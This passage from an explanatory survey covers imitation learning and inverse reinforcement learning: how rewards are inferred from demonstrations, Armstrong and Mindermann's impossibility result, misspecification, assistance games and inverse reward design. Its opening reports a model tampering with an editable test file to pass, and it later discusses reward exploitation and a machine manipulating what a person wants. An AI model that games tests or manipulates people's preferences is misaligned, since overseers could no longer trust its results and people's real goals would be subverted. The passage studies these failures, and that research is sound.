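The tampering probably came from the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues used the same task, also with an editable test file, but included no demonstrations of cheating and saw little tampering. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. It is also unclear whether o4-mini had learned to tamper from its own training reward.

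Adding the discriminator cut cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. If the learner cheats 60% of the time and the demonstrations 10%, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14, of being a demonstration. It gives an honest answer 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69, so honest answers get more reward. This advantage should disappear once the learner cheats as often as the demonstrator, so it doesn't explain why cheating fell below 10%. It also wouldn't help if most of the demonstrations cheated.

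A student can also learn a fault from its teacher's judgements. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide the reward, much as in DAgger an expert labels the states the learner has reached. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two teachers. One favoured correct and shorter answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points. The other favoured overlong, repetitive answers, and its student collapsed into writing them without learning to reason as the teacher did. A teacher may never write such text itself, which would make the probabilities it assigns to that text unreliable as a reward.

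Problems remain when the student trains without the teacher. *The Weakest Link* (2026) warns that copying a teacher strictly can require more than a small student can represent, but that training the student only on the final answer teaches it shortcuts without sound reasoning. DeepSeek saw a related effect when it trained its 7B student further by reinforcement learning. The student drifted into mixing languages unless it was also rewarded for consistency, even though DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the recordings. The new training may have caused this, since a checker that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize mixed languages in the reasoning.

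Inverse reinforcement learning might help to clean up a teacher's demonstrations. *IR$^3$* (2026) infers a reward from a trained model's behaviour and splits it into a legitimate part and a part that reflects exploitation. One remedy it proposes is to fine-tune the model on those of its own answers that score well on the legitimate part without relying on the exploitative part. This can work only if the model sometimes behaves well and the split is correct. The split is hard to verify because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

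## When no written reward lies behind the behaviour

Every trained expert, including a language model that learned to cheat, has a reward behind its behaviour, so an inverse method can treat that behaviour as roughly the best available under some fixed reward. Nobody has written a reward function for a person, and one may not exist.

Suppose a person walks down the corridor, turns back once in cell 3 and then goes on to cell 5. If a trained expert did this, researchers would treat the turn as noise. But a person might have dropped a glove, forgotten which end to walk to, or enjoyed the walk. Each explanation implies something different about what the person wants, and all of them fit the recording.

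Imitation learning still works fairly well when the expert is a person rather than an agent trained on a hidden reward. A learner that matches the person's states and actions serves the intended goal about as well as the person does, whether or not the person maximises anything. Difficulty arises when someone wants to know the goal itself, so that the learner can do better than the person or act in states the person never visited.

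### Three explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

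Their first theorem is that any reward can explain any policy $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The table shows three ways to explain a person who always goes right in the corridor.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for going left |
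| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

All three explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but they have very different implications for what a helpful machine should do. Under the rational explanation, it should help the person go right. Under the anti-rational one, it should keep the person from going right, and under the indifferent one, it has no reason to do anything.

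Even a perfectly rational expert leaves its reward ambiguous, but observers can reduce that ambiguity by watching the expert in several environments. More observation doesn't help here, because the three explanations still fit even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They also adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a machine adopts, there is some reward consistent with the person's behaviour under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

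### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists prefer the simple ones. The same preference might seem to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, which look contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, written $K$. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also produce the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a few extra symbols. In the other direction, a program for the policy becomes an indifferent planner with a few extra symbols. If $c$ is the cost of such an addition, then for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

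$$K(\text{indifferent planner},\ 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p,R) + 2c$$

So no explanation can be much simpler than the indifferent one. The same argument applies to the rational and anti-rational planners in the table, whose rewards just encode the policy.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind when asked again. Armstrong and Mindermann use these points to support their unproved conjecture that the sensible account contains much information that the policy lacks.

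Their case doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. Take the sensible account $(p, R)$, reverse the reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Even if the sensible account were the shortest of all, an account in which the person wants the exact opposite would be only two minus signs longer. One could design a programming language that expresses the right account in a single symbol, but only by already knowing which account is right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

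### Assumptions about how people fall short

People routinely infer each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and expect a machine to need some too. The theorem is therefore compatible with machines learning what people want, if someone supplies the assumptions.

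A modest limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, like the one Kim and colleagues use, rules out the reversed reward, because a competent person would be doing about as badly as possible under it. The limit does not rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

Most inverse methods make the stronger assumption that the person is optimal, or noisily rational, which means choosing better actions with higher probability. Rawat and Rust describe how economists often explain the apparent noise instead. Economists' models let a person know things that the observer cannot see, so a choice that looks random may be the best one given what the person knows. This explains the walker with the dropped glove, but not the one who forgot where to go.

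Noise is a poor model of errors that always go in the same direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. People routinely underestimate how long work takes, but a noise model doesn't capture the direction of that error. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If a machine attributes the student's behaviour to an excessive taste for immediate pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

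Other models address particular failings in demonstrators. Someone who focuses on keeping a cup upright may ignore how close the robot's arm comes to a laptop. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot ask for more demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features. When it infers the reward, it treats the person as more rational about the features they were attending to. The researchers set the two levels of rationality by tuning on simulated human feedback, so the method still relies on a guess about real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume a fixed policy, and studies people who are still learning the task.

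Some biases make it easier to infer what a person values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with a different prize in each direction. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is worth more, so an observer can't tell from the move which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the better prize. But the observer has to know the person is an optimist, because otherwise the same move might suggest that the person doesn't mind falling in.

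One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading its code could show which is true, as long as a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a human Alice, we would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

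### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, and trained it to reproduce the behaviour of simulated demonstrators on small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Once the network had learned how a demonstrator plans, they used it to find the reward that would produce the behaviour seen on a given grid.

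The theorem rules out inferring a reward from behaviour without any assumptions, so both versions of the method assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid, and each adds a further assumption. The first version is given the reward on 7,000 grids and has to infer it on 1,000 others. The second is given no rewards but starts with a network that plans optimally, on the assumption that the demonstrator is roughly competent.

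The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. The first four methods use the neural planner, and the last uses an exact planning algorithm. The naive demonstrator fails to foresee that a small reward along the way will tempt it.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
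|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Noisy, otherwise rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit is small compared with the performance lost by using an inexact neural planner. Their conclusion holds for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best every time even though five of the six were biased, but not for the noisy ones, where the exact planner often failed badly. An exact planner set up to expect noise might have done better, but the comparison doesn't include one. An agent could also score well on the test just by identifying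 the best square and staying there.

A further experiment illustrates the theorem, showing that a model can predict people's behaviour better while being much more wrong about what they want. The researchers dropped the assumption that the demonstrator was competent and trained the planner and the rewards together from a random start. The inferred rewards were then almost useless, earning 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on grids with rearranged walls, this version predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

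All the demonstrators were programs. The assumption that a demonstrator plans the same way across tasks is less likely to hold for humans, since someone may be overconfident about deadlines but timid about money.

### How much a wrong model costs

Any practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the common models are robust to, given unlimited data. The model of a perfectly optimal person is robust to none. The noisily rational model recovers a reward with the correct best policies for anyone who tries every action sometimes and takes the best action most often, such as a person who goes right 60% of the time in every cell. If the person usually turns back in cell 3, the inferred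 reward will wrongly make turning back there worthwhile.

The requirements are stricter if the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. The noisily rational model then works only if everything except its noise level is correct. Both models must have the correct discount factor and a correct description of how actions lead to states.

That analysis counted a reward as either right or wrong, so it did not show how wrong the reward could be when the discount factor is slightly off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the reward error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, can produce a reward error of about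 0.5.

For example, suppose an observer of the corridor believes that the walker does not discount, and considers a reward that adds 1,000 for entering cell 3 and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. Every walk from cell 1 to cell 5 enters and leaves cell 3 equally often, so without discounting the two amounts cancel and the direct walk is still the best. The observer therefore cannot use the recordings to rule this reward out. Now suppose the walker's discount factor is actually 0.99, and an agent trains on this reward with the same factor. Each departure comes one step after an arrival, so it counts for 1% less, and each visit to cell 3 gains the agent nearly 10. The direct walk returns about 16, while stepping in and out of cell 3 forever returns about 400.

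This is a worst case, and an algorithm biased towards small rewards would never select such a function. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their results, provided the true reward is still among the candidates. But how people discount the future remains uncertain, since published estimates vary widely.

They also proved that nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite rewards. Someone who goes right 50.1% of the time and someone who goes right 49.9% of the time are almost impossible to tell apart, though they prefer opposite directions. This example is less alarming than the one about discounting, because a mistake about a faint preference may do little harm. The distance ignores the size of a reward, so it is as large for opposite faint preferences as for opposite strong ones.

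Their general result also describes when a wrong model is safe. The noisily rational model gives a nearly correct reward exactly when the person behaves as the model would under a slightly different reward. For example, a walker might think arriving is worth 9 when it is worth 10. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a compatible conclusion for learners that watch an expert in several environments. If one nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour in all of them, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the expert would, apart from the usual error from limited data. A bias such as short-sightedness may not meet this condition, because the reward that explains it in a short corridor may not explain it in a long one.

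### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses an idealised version of the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this wide open, even though the table removes every practical difficulty of collecting data.

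He argues that if a machine only has to perform as well as an expert, researchers can improve it by making its model of the expert more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model produces a perfect copy, mistakes included. To do better using a learned reward, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so its whole advantage over copying comes from the model of error. Researchers cannot use predictive accuracy to find that model, because accounts that disagree completely about what is a mistake can predict the same actions. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the random start later produced an example.

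Christiano doubts that anyone will write the error model by hand either, since he expects it to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect the brain to contain a tidy goal plus some noise. If evolution optimised people for anything, it was probably reproduction, and most people would not want a machine to pursue that for them.

The best reply is that useful systems don't need a complete theory of human error. Rawat and Rust describe an inverse method that Google Maps applied to 110 million trips. The method fitted a reward with 360 million parameters that trades off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Random errors are also fairly easy to remove without knowing much about a person, because they differ from one occasion to the next. Christiano agrees that the approach can work in narrow domains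 where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company, where people's mistakes are larger and nobody can easily check the result.

It also helps to ask people what they want instead of only watching them. A person could tell the machine that turning back in cell 3 was a mistake. But an answer is also behaviour, and people misjudge their own motives, so the machine needs a model of how answers relate to goals.

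### When the learner cannot do what the person does

A cautious designer might give up on inferring goals and have the machine copy the person, so that it would never do anything the person wouldn't do. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, argues that copying fails when the machine and the person have different abilities.

Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot's successes can always be distinguished from the person's but its failures can't, so the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

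GAIL's measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also rates a robot that always fails as a closer match to the person than one that always stacks slowly. The failing robot scores about 0.59, while the slow one scores the maximum, about 0.69, because its behaviour never overlaps with the person's.

The obvious fix is to hide the time from the discriminator and give it only the blocks' final positions. A slow success then looks the same as a fast one, and the robot can match the person almost exactly. But someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, and the demonstrations don't show whether that is true.

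In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person change as well. The robot tries to pass for the person, and the person has to complete the task while trying to make a discriminator mistake them for the robot. The person would start stacking slowly, giving the robot a success it could copy. This works only if both can do the task by the same means. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they have no shared way to cross a room. The person also needs to understand what gives them away and have time to adapt. Christiano reports no experiments.

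A robot that infers a reward from recordings of a person isn't pushed towards failure, since a tower built slowly can score higher than one that collapses. But if the person always builds a perfect tower quickly, the recordings give no evidence about how to compromise. A robot that can build a tall tower or a stable one, but not both, can't tell from them which the person would prefer.

The learner may also have information that its judge lacks. Suppose that a person draws original pictures and a machine learns to draw by fooling a discriminator. The machine could find one existing picture and make small changes to it, but the discriminator might have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to detect this. Even a judge that is more capable than the machine in general can miss the copying, because only the machine has the information about how it made the drawing. Giving a human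 judge access to the machine's working might help, but this is harder with a discriminator, because the working would immediately show which drawings came from the machine.

### Assistance games

In the usual experiment, the expert behaves as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead treats the person and the robot as two players in one game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it down by watching the person. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

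The change matters because a person who knows the robot is learning may have reason to act differently. The paper describes a turn-based version with a learning phase, after which the robot works alone. A conventional expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward on each of her turns and ignores its effect on the robot's beliefs. The paper proves that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to such an expert, but that the two could generally do better with a different pair of strategies.

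A five-cell corridor with a prize at each end can show why. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching either end finishes the episode. The person and the robot both know that cell 5 is worth 10. Cell 1 is equally likely to be worth 11 or nothing, and only the person knows which. She starts in cell 4 and demonstrates once. The robot will then do the job 100 times, starting from cell 2.

If she acts for herself, she goes right and gets 9. Going left would get her at most 11 − 3 = 8, so she goes right whatever cell 1 is worth, and the robot learns nothing from her choice. From cell 2, the robot can go right for 7, or go left for either 10 or −1, an average of 4.5, so it always goes right.

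If she acts as a teacher, she goes left when cell 1 holds the prize and right when it doesn't. She loses 1 by going left. The robot then earns 10 per trip instead of 7, a total gain of 300.

A trained expert is an extreme case of the person who acts for herself, since its training didn't reward it for being informative. Experiments with trained experts may therefore underestimate how much a cooperative human could teach. They could also overestimate it, because people are less consistent than trained experts and may be poor teachers.

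Both players also have to understand the lesson in the same way. Suppose the robot doesn't know the possible values of cell 1 and assumes the person is acting for herself. When she goes left to teach it, the robot will take the move as her preference and infer that cell 1 is worth at least 12, since otherwise she would have gone right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to assistance games. The robot needs a model of how the person chooses actions given what she wants, and it cannot infer that model from her behaviour alone. The theory also assumes that the person knows the reward, but someone designing a city may not know what they want until they see the options.

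A robot that acts alongside a person can also change what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that assigns a high probability to someone's present goals being their real ones, but a small probability to whatever they pursue after manipulation also being a real goal. The expected reward may then be higher for making the person want something easy to provide than for serving their present goals. The formalism can represent this manipulation as overriding the person's reward, but a machine will avoid it only if its assumptions count the change as a loss.

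### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same reasoning to the person who writes a reward function. The designer has a goal and writes a formula for it with particular environments in mind. Inverse reward design treats the formula as an observation about that goal, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats the formula as the goal itself.

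The method needs a model of how designers choose formulas. It assumes that they tend to pick ones that work well in the environments they had in mind:

$$P(\text{formula} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta\, G_{\text{goal}}(\text{agent trained on the formula})}$$

where $G_{\text{goal}}$ is the return that the agent earns in those environments under the intended goal, and $\beta$ is large for a careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible goal, given the formula.

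Suppose the corridor's owner wrote "−1 per step" before anyone added the door beside cell 1. The owner may have wanted the agent to finish quickly, by any exit, or arriving in cell 5 may have been worth 10 all along. The formula worked equally well for both goals in the old corridor, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other.

In the new corridor, an agent that takes the formula literally leaves through the door. An agent that considers both goals equally likely walks to cell 5, because walking there returns −4 under one goal and 6 under the other, an average of 1, while leaving returns −1 under either. It could also notice that the best action now depends on which goal is correct, and ask the owner.

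Caution alone would not have been enough, because an agent that prepares for the worst case compares −1 for leaving with −4 for walking, and leaves. Designers who want cautious behaviour have to choose what the agent should be cautious about. For instance, an agent that compares how much it could lose under each goal by choosing wrongly would walk, because walking loses at most 3 and leaving could lose 7.

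Inverse reward design's assumption about designers is plausible in one respect, because many of the rewards people wrote for Hungry Thirsty in Booth and colleagues' study worked in one layout but failed in another. But the method can consider only the goals on its list, so it cannot infer that the owner also wants a quiet walker if none of those goals involves noise.
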